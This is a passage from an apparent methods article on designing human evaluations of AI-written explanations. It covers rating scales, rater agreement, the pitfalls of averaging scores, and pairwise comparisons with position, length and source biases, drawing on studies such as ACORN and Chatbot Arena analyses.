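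Practice had not improved much in a later sample. Ruan, Wang and Wan (2024), in *Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines*, found 677 papers with human evaluations at three large conferences from 2020 to 2022. Only 202 of them, about 30%, released their instructions to raters. Trained annotators found flaws in 77% of the released instructions, most often ambiguous definitions and unclear rating criteria. One set defined the better image caption as the one that was "more descriptive and/or figurative". Two raters could both follow that definition and choose different captions, one for its plain description and the other for its metaphor.

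Belz, Mille and Howcroft (2020) write in *Disentangling the properties of human evaluation methods* that it is generally unclear which evaluations are comparable. Precise criteria, however, can be slow and expensive to apply. Gehrmann and colleagues describe a protocol for checking factual accuracy that produced high agreement, but each 300-word text took 20 to 30 minutes and cost about $30. Most studies of explanations will have to use a less thorough protocol, but they can still print the exact question put to raters at no extra cost.

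### When raters reject the answer

Even when a question about an explanation is clear, raters who think the answer is wrong may judge a good argument for it to be bad. Wiegreffe and colleagues noticed this in pilot studies but did not measure the size of the effect. It could arise often, because people often disagree about the right answer. When three of the e-ViL researchers labeled 100 pairs of images and sentences, all three agreed on only 54.

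One remedy is to give the model the correct answer and tell raters to accept it, as the GPT-3 study did. Saha and colleagues also supplied the correct answer, and discarded items whose answer the human explanation writers disputed. This approach can keep a representative sample, although discarding disputed items removes some of the difficult ones. Supplying the answer also narrows the claim to how well a model explains answers it is given, which may differ from how well it explains its own.

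Another remedy is to let the model answer and keep only the items it gets right. Kayser and colleagues took 300 correctly answered items for each combination of model and dataset. Raters had to answer each question themselves first, and the researchers ignored the ratings of anyone who got it wrong, which left 34 of the 3,600 explanations with no ratings.

Because the models answered different questions correctly, they could not all be evaluated on the same ones. The researchers considered using only questions that every model had answered correctly, but this would have favored questions the weakest model could answer, and future models might have failed some of them. Instead, they shuffled each test set once and took the first 300 correct answers from each model, which kept the overlap as large as possible. The study therefore measures how well a model explains its correct answers.

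Wiegreffe and colleagues warn that this remedy may overestimate quality, and their data allow a partial check. When GPT-3 had to answer the questions itself, it was right on 50.8% of the CommonsenseQA questions and 46% of the SNLI items, so the filter would have removed about half of each sample. On CommonsenseQA, mean label support was 0.7 where GPT-3 had answered correctly and 0.3 where it had not. Factuality and generality were also higher where it had been right, but new information was lower, and acceptability was 0.5 in both groups. On SNLI, label support and acceptability were slightly higher where GPT-3 had been wrong. The filter would thus have raised several of GPT-3's ratings on CommonsenseQA, but not acceptability on either dataset. However, all of these explanations were for correct answers, so the check does not cover explanations of GPT-3's mistakes.

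A third option is to score the answers and the explanations separately. Kayser and colleagues report a model's accuracy, its average explanation score on correctly answered items, and the product of the two. The product treats every explanation of a wrong answer as worthless. These are the results for VQA-X, a set of questions about images:

| Model | Answers correct (%) | Explanation score | Combined score |
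|---|---|---|---|
| e-UG | 80.5 | 71.5 | 57.6 |
| RVT | 68.6 | 67.1 | 46.0 |
| PJ-X | 76.4 | 65.4 | 49.9 |
| FME | 75.5 | 63.2 | 47.7 |

RVT has the second-best explanations but the worst combined score, because it answers fewer questions correctly. The combined score suits a claim about the whole system, but it is a misleading measure of explanation because a model can improve it without explaining anything better. Giving zero to every explanation of a wrong answer is also a simplification, as the researchers acknowledge. An explanation that exposes a mistake may be what a user needs. If a study reports all three numbers, readers can at least see where a difference comes from.

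### Choosing the items and the main outcome

The claim a study can make also depends on which items the raters see. Saha and colleagues ranked Winogrande items by difficulty, measured by another language model's confidence in the right answer during training, and compared explanations for 100 of the easiest and 100 of the hardest. On the easy items, GPT-3's explanations supported the answer almost as well as human ones. On the hard items, human explanations led by 40 points on supportiveness and 38 on generalizability.

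Sampling from the extremes is a good way to test whether difficulty matters, but the average of the two groups does not describe the whole dataset, because most items lie in between. To make a claim about the whole dataset, a researcher should draw items at random, or sample each level of difficulty and weight the results by that level's share of the dataset. Other choices can narrow a sample in ways that are harder to notice. Sun and colleagues picked their 40 claims at random, but used explanations from only one of their models, chosen for its good automatic scores. Participants also saw only items labeled true or false, in equal numbers, so the human study left out the neutral items included in the automatic tests.

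A study with several criteria and datasets can also produce more than one winner. In the fact-checking study, the second version of CLUE had a better average rank than the first on all five criteria for claims from DRUID, but the first was better on all five for claims from HealthVer, the other dataset. With the datasets combined, the second version led on three criteria and the first on two, including overall quality, so a researcher could present either version as the better one. Testing more criteria also raises the risk of finding a difference by chance. If five criteria were unrelated and a researcher tested each at the 5% level, at least one would show a false difference about 23% of the time. Real criteria overlap, which lowers that figure, but it stays above 5%.

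The remedy is to name one main outcome before collecting any data. Few researchers do anything similar. In a survey that Gehrmann and colleagues cite, only 13% of papers stated their hypotheses. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) offers a template for recording an experiment's design, mostly through multiple-choice questions, and a researcher could fill in much of it before the study begins. The main outcome can be stated in one sentence, such as "On 250 randomly chosen CommonsenseQA questions, with the correct answer supplied, at least two of three raters will accept 80% or more of the explanations." GPT-3's explanations, at 77.9%, would have narrowly missed this threshold.

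## Building the rating task

After choosing a claim and a set of criteria, a researcher has to turn them into a form for raters to fill in. Details of the form, such as the number of points on a scale or whether two questions share a page, can affect the scores. *ACORN* (Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2024) gives a detailed example. Five raters answered eight questions about each of 3,500 explanations, which produced 140,000 ratings.

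### ACORN as a model task

Half of the explanations concern CommonsenseQA questions, and the other half concern BCOPA, which asks which of two events is the more likely cause or result of a third. Crowdworkers wrote some and GPT-3.5 wrote others. These are the eight questions, ordered by how well raters agreed on them.

| Criterion | What the rater decides | Possible answers | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
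| Supports | Which answer does the explanation justify? | One of the answers, or none | 0.87 |
| Contrastive | Does it clearly show the difference between the answers? | Yes, no | 0.78 |
| Related | Is it relevant to the question and the answers? | Yes, no | 0.66 |
| Overall | How good is it overall? | 1 to 5 stars | 0.61 |
| New information | How much new information does it add in support of the answer? | None, some, sufficient, ample | 0.44 |
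| Unnecessary information | Does it contain unnecessary statements? | Yes, no | 0.43 |
| Factual | Are the stated facts generally true? | Yes, no, not applicable | 0.40 |
| Well-written | Is it coherent, grammatical and fluent? | Yes, no | 0.37 |

Raters agreed most when they could check the text against the answer options. Agreement on writing may have been low because that question combines three qualities, so a fluent sentence with a grammatical slip could get either answer. Lopsided answers may have lowered alpha for factuality, since the majority vote was "yes" for 84% of explanations. *Frankentext* (2025), a study of machine-assembled stories, attributes some of its own low agreement figures to this effect. But lopsided answers don't always lower alpha that much. The majority found 93% of explanations relevant, and alpha for that question was still 0.66, so raters must have largely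 agreed on which ones were irrelevant.

ACORN's alpha for new information was far higher than the near-zero values for GPT-3's and ECQA's explanations in the GPT-3 study. ACORN mixes very poor explanations with very good ones, which makes it easier for raters to agree. The researchers also selected their raters carefully. About 700 people took a qualification test, 201 went on to trial rounds, and the researchers picked 28 of those by hand. They used the trial rounds to find and fix unclear passages in the guidelines.

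One explanation shows why it helps to ask raters both an overall question and specific ones. For a question about why a woman woke up, GPT-3.5 wrote that "Taking sleeping pills is a direct cause of awakening", whereas a snoring husband is only an indirect cause. Raters judged this explanation well-written, relevant, contrastive and free of unnecessary statements, but also false, and gave it one star overall. Averaging their answers to the specific questions would have given it a decent score.

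### Yes/no, five points or a continuous line

ACORN uses different scales for different criteria. Whether an explanation contrasts two answers is close to a yes/no question, while the amount of new information comes in degrees. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) takes a similar approach in its scoring guides for language models that act as judges. It uses yes/no questions for criteria where the team could not describe five distinct levels that even human experts could apply accurately.

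When several scales would make sense, the choice seems to matter less than one might expect. Khashabi, Stanovsky and colleagues (2021) tested this in *GENIE*, a system for running human evaluations. Raters judged one model's answers to 360 science questions, once with a yes/no question and once with five labels from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Three people rated each answer, and the researchers repeated the exercise on three weekdays. Both scales gave broadly stable results across the days, though the five-point average varied slightly less.

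The numerical range also had little effect in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Twelve graduate students scored 150 items three times, on scales from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which *Counting on Consensus* (2026) describes as the usual choice for continuous ratings. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between items rather than noise or bias. The reliability of the twelve-person average was 0.957, 0.941 and 0.953 respectively. Raters could use fractions on every scale, though, so even the 0-to-5 scale was effectively continuous, and the study doesn't show whether the range matters when raters can give only whole points.

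Gehrmann and colleagues report that Belz and Kow found similar results with discrete and continuous scales, but that raters preferred the continuous ones. A researcher can therefore choose the scale that fits the claim being tested. If the claim is that 80% of explanations are acceptable, a yes/no question measures this directly. A five- or seven-point scale suits a claim about degrees of quality. A continuous scale is safer when two systems are close, because rounding to whole points can hide or even reverse a small difference.

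### Labels and examples

A number means little until the raters know what it stands for. ACORN's guidelines describe what each number of stars means. Another option is to label only the two ends of the scale, which takes less work but leaves each rater to decide what a 3 is. Describing every point does not guarantee agreement. In *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025), two raters used a fully described five-point scale, and their agreement was only fair, with a weighted kappa of 0.324. (Kappa, like alpha, corrects for chance.)

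The five points on that scale were excellent, very good, good, fair and very poor. Three of the five are clearly favorable, and the drop from "fair" to "very poor" sounds larger than the drop from "very good" to "good". A researcher who codes these labels as 5 to 1 and averages them treats the two drops as equal.

Worked examples can show raters what the labels mean. ACORN's guidelines contain three, plus answers to workers' questions. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) offers a sensible way to select examples. It took sentences that people had already rated and chose those with strong agreement and a mean rating close to a key point on the scale. No sentence averaged 7 out of 7, so those averaging 6.7 or more could illustrate the top of the scale. The examples went into instructions for language models, but the same procedure would work for human raters. It requires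 a first round of ratings, which a pilot can supply.

### One criterion per page or several

ACORN's raters answered all eight questions on one form. This saves time, because they read each explanation only once, but their opinion on one criterion may influence their answers about another. Gehrmann and colleagues report that collecting criteria in separate tasks makes the ratings less correlated but costs more. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes a competition between text generators whose organizers collected ratings of quality and naturalness in separate tasks, and showed raters the input data when asking about quality.

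ACORN used GPT-3.5 to improve the fluency of some explanations, without giving it any further context, so that good writing would not always accompany good content. This allows a rough check of whether good writing inflated the other scores.

| Source | Well-written | New information (0 to 3) | Overall (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E, original | 34% | 0.32 | 1.89 |
| CoS-E, improved fluency | 72% | 0.42 | 2.06 |
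| COPA-SSE, original | 45% | 0.84 | 2.38 |
| COPA-SSE, improved fluency | 82% | 0.85 | 2.81 |

COPA-SSE is an earlier collection of crowdworkers' explanations for BCOPA. The share of well-written explanations rose by nearly 40 percentage points in both cases, but ratings of new information hardly changed. These raters could evidently separate form from content, even when rating both on a single page. The comparison is inexact because only some of the originals were rewritten, and the rewriting could have changed their content slightly. Less carefully selected raters might also do worse.

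Collecting the overall score and the specific ones on a single page can still strengthen the link between them. Brassard and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict the stars from the other answers, and new information accounted for 58% of the model's predictive importance, compared with 20% for factuality. In the GPT-3 study, where raters judged acceptability in a separate run, new information was almost unrelated to acceptability. ACORN's wider range of quality and its four-level question probably explain part of this difference. But raters who have just ticked "none" for new information may also feel obliged to give few stars, even though the instructions told them to judge overall quality independently.

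### Order, repeats and test items

Raters get tired, and a mediocre explanation looks better after a terrible one. Shuffling the items separately for each rater keeps these effects from favoring one system. Li, Zhao and colleagues shuffled both the items and the order in which raters used the three scales.

Giving the same rater every system's output for an item also helps. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) reports that this grouping roughly doubled the stability of results for English-to-German translation, compared with assigning outputs freely. Stability here means the chance that a repeat of the study would rank the systems in an order consistent with every significant difference the first one found. The scores came from errors marked by professional translators, not from direct ratings, but the benefit should carry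 over to explanations because a rater who is strict or dislikes a certain topic lowers every system's score equally.

Repeated items show whether raters agree with themselves. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two texts on three five-point scales, and later rated some pairs again with the texts in reverse order. Depending on the scale, raters gave the same score to between 16 and 19 of the 24 repeated pairs, and no score changed by more than one point. Agreement between different raters was much weaker on two of the scales, with alphas of 0.37 for overall similarity and 0.33 for similarity of meaning. Carelessness cannot explain most of that disagreement. The raters had consistent but different views of what makes two texts similar, which could not have been learned from alpha alone.

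Test items with known answers also catch raters who do not read. Khashabi and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's outputs with gold answers, which should score well, and another 5% with gold answers to other questions, which should score badly. The mismatched answers look fine at a glance, so they expose raters who judge only the writing. A study of explanations could swap explanations between questions in the same way.

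### What ratings provide that comparisons do not

The most obvious benefit of ratings is that they show how good a set of explanations is, not just whether it is better than another. ACORN's CoS-E explanations averaged 1.89 stars, while a new set that crowdworkers wrote for BCOPA averaged 4.32.

Ratings also let researchers count how many explanations fall below a threshold. The average across the whole dataset was 3.07 stars, but 29% of explanations received a majority verdict of one or two stars. That share matters more than the average to someone who plans to show the explanations to readers. The 29% figure is also slightly low, because the researchers broke tied votes in favor of the better label.

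Another benefit is a profile of strengths and weaknesses. The table compares ECQA's explanations with those GPT-3.5 wrote for the same dataset.

| | GPT-3.5 | ECQA (human) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall (1 to 5) | 3.20 | 3.05 |
| Well-written | 97% | 57% |
| New information (0 to 3) | 1.00 | 1.29 |
| Unnecessary information | 4% | 11% |
| Contrastive | 1% | 96% |

The GPT-3.5 and ECQA explanations have nearly the same overall score, but for different reasons. GPT-3.5 wrote cleaner sentences, while ECQA's writers added more information and almost always explained why the other answers were wrong. The earlier study found a similar near-draw between GPT-3 and ECQA. A pairwise design can also ask which text is better on each criterion, but it would show only the differences between the two sets, not that GPT-3.5 almost never explained why the other answers were wrong.

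Finally, researchers can add systems to a rating study later without having the old ones judged again. Khashabi and colleagues made this a principle of GENIE and required an absolute score for every system. This works only if the measurement stays the same. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a study in which running the same evaluation on Mechanical Turk on different days of the week produced different results. GENIE always posts its tasks on weekdays at 10 a.m. Pacific time. A researcher who adds a system a year later can have some of the original explanations rated again and compare their old and new scores to check whether the scale has shifted.

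### The case against averaging

All of these uses except the share below a threshold rely on averages. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, argue that an average rating can misrepresent what raters prefer. They treat a rating as an estimate of a text's utility to the rater, using the economic term for the benefit a person gets from something. A system's average rating then estimates the utility of a typical output. Ranking systems by this average is valid only under several conditions, which studies rarely state.

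The first condition is that the steps between ratings are equal. Suppose one system always gets 3 stars and another gets 1 and 5 equally often, so both average 3. If a 1 means that the explanation is useless and a 3 means that it is adequate, a reader may lose more by going from 3 to 1 than they gain by going from 3 to 5. Such a reader would prefer the first system, but the averages would not show this preference. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a survey in which 31 of 38 papers with such scales assumed equal steps and only one justified the assumption.

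Even if the steps are equal, rounding to whole numbers distorts the scores. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky assume that raters round up, so that anything above 2 and up to 3 gets a 3. Rounding then raises every score, possibly by more for one system than for the other. The following made-up case shows how this can reverse a result.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True value of its explanations | Always 2.9 | 2.1 half the time, 3.1 the other half |
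| Average true value | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Scores after rounding up | Always 3 | 3 half the time, 4 the other half |
| Average score | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Average amount added by rounding | 0.1 | 0.9 |

System A is better by 0.3 points, but rounding up adds 0.8 points more to B's score than to A's, so B finishes 0.5 ahead. Rounding reverses a ranking whenever it favors the worse system by more than the true gap. Since rounding up always adds less than one point, it cannot reverse a true gap of a full point or more. But small gaps are common, because new systems often improve only slightly on old ones.

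The reversal can also happen when raters round to the nearest whole number instead of rounding up. A system always worth 3.4 scores 3, while one worth 2.6 half the time and 3.6 the other half scores 3.5, even though its true average is only 3.1.

Averaging across raters adds another difficulty, because they use different parts of the scale. If two raters each give system A 55 out of 100 and system B 50, while a third gives A 40 and B 80, B wins by an average of 60 to 50, although two of the three raters prefer A. We can't tell from the scores whether the third rater sees a difference eight times as large as the others do or just uses more of the scale.

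Raters need shared end points for their scores to be comparable. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky draw on a 2003 proof by the computer scientist Craig Boutilier, which requires everyone to agree on the best and worst outcomes and give them the same two scores. They suggest that translation may meet this condition, since a researcher can show raters a correct and an incorrect translation. Open-ended writing cannot, because good outputs are too varied. Explanations of everyday facts lie in between. Most people would agree that "being employed applying for job" belongs near the bottom, but a child and a teacher may disagree about the best possible explanation.

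Their last objection is that a system can have a high average rating even when some of its outputs are bad enough to make it unusable. A company may refuse to release a chatbot that is usually excellent but occasionally offensive, and the same goes for a system whose explanations are occasionally dangerous. The researcher can address this simply by reporting the share of unacceptable outputs along with the average.

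The critique proves mathematically that reversals can happen, but it doesn't show that they are frequent. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also ran an experiment with stories, in which average ratings recovered only two of five expected preferences.

### How well the remedies work

Their main recommendation is to replace whole points with a continuous scale. This solves the rounding problem, since a rater can give System A 2.9 and System B 2.1 or 3.1. It helps less with unequal steps, because a rater may still treat the distance from 0 to 20 as more important than the distance from 80 to 100, and nothing on the scale would show it.

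They also recommend reference examples for the best and worst scores. In *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, Santhanam and Shaikh (2019) tested a version with only one reference. Forty people rated chatbot replies on a six-point scale. Another 40 saw a human reply with a fixed value of 100 and scored the chatbot replies relative to it, from 0 to 999. Agreement on coherence, measured by the intraclass correlation, was 0.77 on the six-point scale and 0.92 with the human reference.

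However, the correlation between readability and coherence ratings also rose, from 0.1 on the six-point scale to 0.79 with the reference, so the two criteria became much harder to tell apart. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect that raters relied too heavily on the number 100. If everyone stays close to the same number, agreement rises whether or not the judgments improve. The study changed the scale and added the reference at the same time, so it cannot separate their effects. Researchers who use reference examples should therefore check in a pilot that raters still distinguish the criteria.

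Standardizing is a remedy that researchers can apply after collecting the data. They subtract each rater's average from that rater's scores and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread:

z = (rating − rater's average) ÷ rater's standard deviation

Standardizing each rater's scores gives identical results for a lenient rater who alternates between 4 and 5 and a strict one who alternates between 1 and 2. *ELQA* (2022), which had people rate answers to questions about English from 1 to 5, used this method because some raters could be more generous than others even if they ranked the systems the same way. In the translation study, Riley and colleagues found that standardizing made rankings modestly more stable when raters had equal workloads and each judged every system's output for an item. It helped more when the design lacked those features, so it is mainly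 useful for correcting an unbalanced study.

Standardizing sets every rater's average to 0, so the scores no longer show whether the explanations were good. It also treats a rater with a high average as lenient, though that rater may have received better explanations. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky add that it fails when a rater's steps between scale points are unequal, because dividing all the scores by one number changes every step by the same proportion.

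Ordinal models allow for unequal steps between scores by treating each score as a range of underlying quality and estimating the boundaries between ranges from the data. A 3 has to be better than a 2, but not by any fixed amount. Gehrmann and colleagues cite evidence that treating ordered scores as evenly spaced also makes a study less likely to detect real differences.

However, neither standardizing nor an ordinal model can undo the reversal in the table. System A always scored 3, and System B scored 3 or 4. Any method that preserves the order of the scores will rank B higher, because the rater's choice of a whole number discarded the information that A was worth 2.9. If systems are likely to be close, the researcher has to choose a finer scale before collecting the ratings.

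### When averaging does little harm

Averages of yes/no answers avoid the objection about unequal steps, because a yes/no scale has only one step. They do not show how far each explanation was above or below the threshold for acceptability, but researchers do not need that information to claim that a certain share of explanations is acceptable.

Rounding also matters less when each system's explanations vary widely in quality. The example depends on every explanation being just above or just below a whole number. If quality is spread smoothly over several points, rounding up adds about half a point to both systems' average scores, so the effect mostly cancels out. Differences between raters also reduce the effect, since they may place the boundary between a 2 and a 3 at different points. If every rater scores both systems, differences in leniency cancel out, but differences in how much of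 the scale they use do not.

In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, Steen and Markert (2021) had 60 people rate summaries of 100 news articles from 1 to 7, with three people rating each summary. Each article had four machine-generated summaries and one reference summary. Alpha was only 0.22 for coherence and 0.27 for repetition, so individual scores were unreliable. But individual disagreements largely averaged out. The researchers repeatedly split the data into two halves with no raters or articles in common and compared the systems' average scores. The correlation between halves averaged 0.96 for coherence and 0.95 for repetition.

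This shows that the averages were repeatable, but not that they were correct, because if all raters round in the same way, both halves will contain the same error. A serious distortion is unlikely, though, because a separate group of people ranked the summaries directly, and their order of the systems was compatible with the one from the ratings. The average coherence scores also ranged from 3.52 to 5.25, so rounding could not have reversed the largest gaps.

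### Scores bunched at the top

A scale stops being useful when nearly every output gets the highest score, which is called a ceiling effect. Steen and Markert found this when measuring repetition. Most of the ratings were 7, meaning no repetition at all, and they could not reliably separate the best machine summarizer from the reference summaries. They avoided a similar problem with fluency by dropping that criterion before the main study, after early checks showed that recent systems all wrote fluently.

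In ACORN, the researchers rated BCOPA explanations written by GPT-3.5 and new ones written by crowdworkers they had told to contrast the two options.

| | GPT-3.5 | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Well-written | 100% | 97% |
| Related | 100% | 100% |
| Unnecessary information | 0% | 1% |
| Contrastive | 95% | 95% |
| New information (0 to 3) | 1.75 | 1.94 |
| Overall (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.32 |

The yes/no questions worked well across the whole dataset but are almost uninformative here. Only the two graded questions can still show a difference. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and explanations from current ones will probably reach these maximum scores more often.

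A small pilot can reveal a ceiling effect if the researcher counts how often raters choose each score for each rating question and system. An average alone can mislead, since 4.2 out of 5 may come from a mixture of 4s and 5s or from mostly 5s and a few 1s. The pilot should also include some deliberately bad explanations, such as ones swapped between the questions being explained. If these also score highly, the rating question is unclear or the raters are not reading carefully. If they score badly while nearly all the real explanations get top marks, the high scores reflect real quality on that rating question.

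The researcher can report that result and move the main study to something harder. They could replace a yes/no question with a graded one, as ACORN did for new information, where only 2% of explanations reached "ample". They could also choose more difficult items, since only the hard Winogrande items clearly separated human explanations from GPT-3's on supportiveness.

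## Building the side-by-side task

A side-by-side task can record which of two explanations a rater prefers, even when nearly every explanation gets top marks on a rating scale. The form may contain only two texts and one question, but the researcher still has to decide which texts to pair, what to show with them and which answers to allow.

Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, used a design that is worth copying and would need little change to suit explanations. They compared stories that language models wrote from complete instructions with stories the same models wrote as the instructions arrived one at a time. Raters saw the full task, a checklist of its requirements and the two stories, labeled A and B in random order. They judged instruction-following and overall quality separately, each time rating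 one story clearly better or slightly better, or calling a tie. Only one person judged each of the 30 pairs, so the study couldn't measure whether raters agreed.

### Which texts to pair and what to show with them

Both texts should respond to the same item, or raters will be comparing questions as well as explanations. The choice of pairs also determines how far the result applies. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether people prefer a chatbot's answers when it uses remembered facts about them. The same model answered each question twice, once with the memories and once without. The researchers had a language model screen 100 pairs per participant and kept the 15 in which memory made the most difference. This gives raters a difference to judge, but the results no longer describe a typical question, where memory may change very little. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing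 Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, instead paired translation systems of similar quality, because small differences are the hard case in practice. Unless a study reports how it selected its pairs, readers can't tell which cases a 70% win rate covers.

Paired texts often differ in length, and people tend to choose the longer one, as they did in 60.2% of the comparisons in *PRIMEAPE* (2026). In *Polyrating*, Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024) studied votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. They estimated that differences in length shifted a model's rating by about 41 points on average, when only 50 points separated the best model from the tenth best. Longer answers may contain more information, so neither figure isolates the effect of length. Cutting the texts to equal length would remove content,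 but a researcher can instead report the win rate separately for pairs of similar length and check whether the system that leads overall still leads.

Raters also need to see whatever the texts refer to. Song and colleagues gave translators the passage surrounding each translated segment. Raters of explanations similarly need the question, the answer and any other options an explanation argues against. Without these, a sound argument can look like padding, which may have happened to ECQA's points against options the raters couldn't see.

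### Random placement

People sometimes favor an option because of its position. In an experiment in *First Is Best* (Carney and Banaji, 2012), people were more likely to choose the first of two consumer items shown in quick succession. *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions* describes a 1977 study in which people tended to prefer the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings, and notes that other studies have found both attraction to the edges and avoidance of them. Because the direction of the bias is hard to predict, the researcher should randomize which explanation appears on which side for every pair.

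Suppose a tenth of all votes go to the text on the left regardless of content. If system A is always on the left and the two systems are equally good, A wins by 55 to 45. Randomizing which system appears on the left brings this back to 50–50 on average. But a tenth of the votes still don't depend on content, so real differences look slightly smaller, and a true lead of 60 to 40 would appear as 59 to 41.

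Position seems to have only a small effect when people judge texts. *PARIKSHA* (2024) repeated 10% of its comparisons with the sides flipped, and people's choices were over 90% consistent on average. Dekoninck and colleagues estimated the effect at under 3 rating points for human voters, compared with about 38 for language model judges. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people chose the second response almost exactly half the time.

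Left and right choices can balance overall even when individual raters favor opposite sides, so the researcher should check each rater's choices. *SIPO* (2025), a study of image generation, discarded the work of raters who picked the same side almost every time. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, kept such votes and estimated how strongly each rater reacted to position or irrelevant features such as background design. Their method preserves data from raters who are biased only when tired or unsure.

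### Hiding the source

Labels can matter more than position. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) asked 556 people to compare pairs of passages written in a given literary style and choose the one in each pair that matched the style better. One passage was by the French writer Raymond Queneau, shown in English translation, and the other was by GPT-4.

| Labels on the passages | Share of choices for GPT-4's passage |
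|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| Correct | 47.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% |

GPT-4 had a modest lead when participants didn't know the source, but the lead disappeared when the sources were correctly labeled. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) also found in *Human Bias in the Face of AI* that raters strongly preferred texts labeled as human, even when the labels were false. Without labels, the raters could not tell human from machine text.

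Removing the labels may not hide the source, because formatting and stock phrases can also reveal it. Haverals and Martin also deleted phrases such as "Here is the rewritten version:" from GPT-4's output, and kept all mention of AI out of the unlabeled condition. The researcher has to leave in clues that are part of the quality being tested, such as the broken grammar in CoS-E. To check how well the blinding worked, the researcher can ask raters to guess the sources after their last comparison. If they guess well, their votes may partly reflect their opinion of machines.

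### Ties and degrees of preference

A forced choice produces a winner for every pair, but a rater who sees no difference has to guess. A 50–50 result could then mean that nobody had a preference or that two groups had strong and opposite ones. A tie option distinguishes these cases. In the near-draw between GPT-3 and ECQA, only 9.7% of votes were ties, so raters usually preferred one of the texts.

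A large number of ties may reflect easy items rather than equally good systems. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined three sets of Chatbot Arena votes, of which 30–40% were ties. In the largest set, ties were 37% more likely on very easy questions and 35% more likely on highly objective ones, but hardly depended on how close the two models' ratings were. A researcher who gets many ties should check whether the items were too easy before concluding that the systems are equally good.

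A single tie button also combines pairs in which both texts are good with pairs in which both are bad. Wiegreffe and colleagues gave raters a separate option for each, although their results tables merged the two. Chatbot Arena has a "both are bad" button. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed about 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that had not changed and found that this button received an average of 17.1% of votes.

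The "both are bad" button recovers some information about absolute quality because it is in effect a yes/no rating within the comparison. Like other ratings, it can drift as raters change their standard for what counts as bad. For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that people judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

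Raters who can reject both answers don't always do so when they should. In *PARIKSHA*, people still picked a winner in 53% of the comparisons where they had found made-up information in both answers. So even with this option, a win is weak evidence that the winning answer was acceptable.

In a graded comparison, raters also say how much better the winner is. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* could call an answer slightly or much better, and ten of them repeated some comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first said "much better", but in 17 of 29 (58.6%) where they had said "slightly better". The gap is in the expected direction, but the numbers are too small to be sure of it. Without grades, a slight preference that the rater might soon reverse counts as much as a firm one.

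### Separate criteria and written reasons

Raters can choose the better text overall and also on separate criteria, which shows where each text is better. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend always including the overall question, because the criteria depend on one another and there is no simple way to combine them.

Asking raters for a reason is another way to explain their votes. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* invited participants to add notes. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) asked people which of two cases of AI bias deserved review first, then let them select a reason: the size of the disparity, the situation, the groups involved or something else. Fixed options are easy to count but cover only the reasons the researcher thought of. Notes can reveal unexpected reasons, such as a neater layout, but they take time to write and read, and many raters will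 skip them if they are optional. A practical compromise is to collect notes in a pilot and turn the common reasons into options for the main study.

### What raters notice side by side

The format's main strength is that raters don't need a shared scale, so it matters little whether they are strict or lenient. Votes on unchanged models support this. The share of "both are bad" votes rose during 2024, but Chen and colleagues found no trend in how often the stronger model won when voters picked a winner.

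Showing two texts side by side also makes an error in one stand out against the other. Song and colleagues had professional translators mark errors in translations, first one at a time and later in pairs. The researchers reviewed 50 segments from one Chinese-to-English system. Many of the accuracy errors that translators marked in the paired task had gone unmarked when they saw the translation alone. The translators also became more consistent about errors that appeared in both translations, marking the same words 67.5% of the time rather than 26.8%. The paired task took place a year after the single one, so experience may account for part of the improvement.

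The same should happen with explanations. If one says sleeping pills wake people up and the other says they put people to sleep, the rater knows at least one is wrong. When both make the same mistake, the rater has no such clue, and the mistake has little effect on which one the rater picks.

### How a majority of wins can mislead

A plain vote doesn't show how good the texts are or how far apart they are in quality. Suppose raters compare explanations from systems A and B for 100 questions, and A wins 60 comparisons narrowly and loses 40 badly. The table counts these results first as plain votes and then with the penalties Song and colleagues used, 1 point for a worse text and 2 for a much worse one.

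| | System A | System B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins | 60 | 40 | A |
| Penalty points | 40 × 2 = 80 | 60 × 1 = 60 | B |

B ranks higher if a bad loss counts more than 1.5 times (60/40) as much as a slight one. Whether it should depends on how much a bad explanation would harm its readers, which the votes don't measure. The answer will differ between a trivia website and a hospital.

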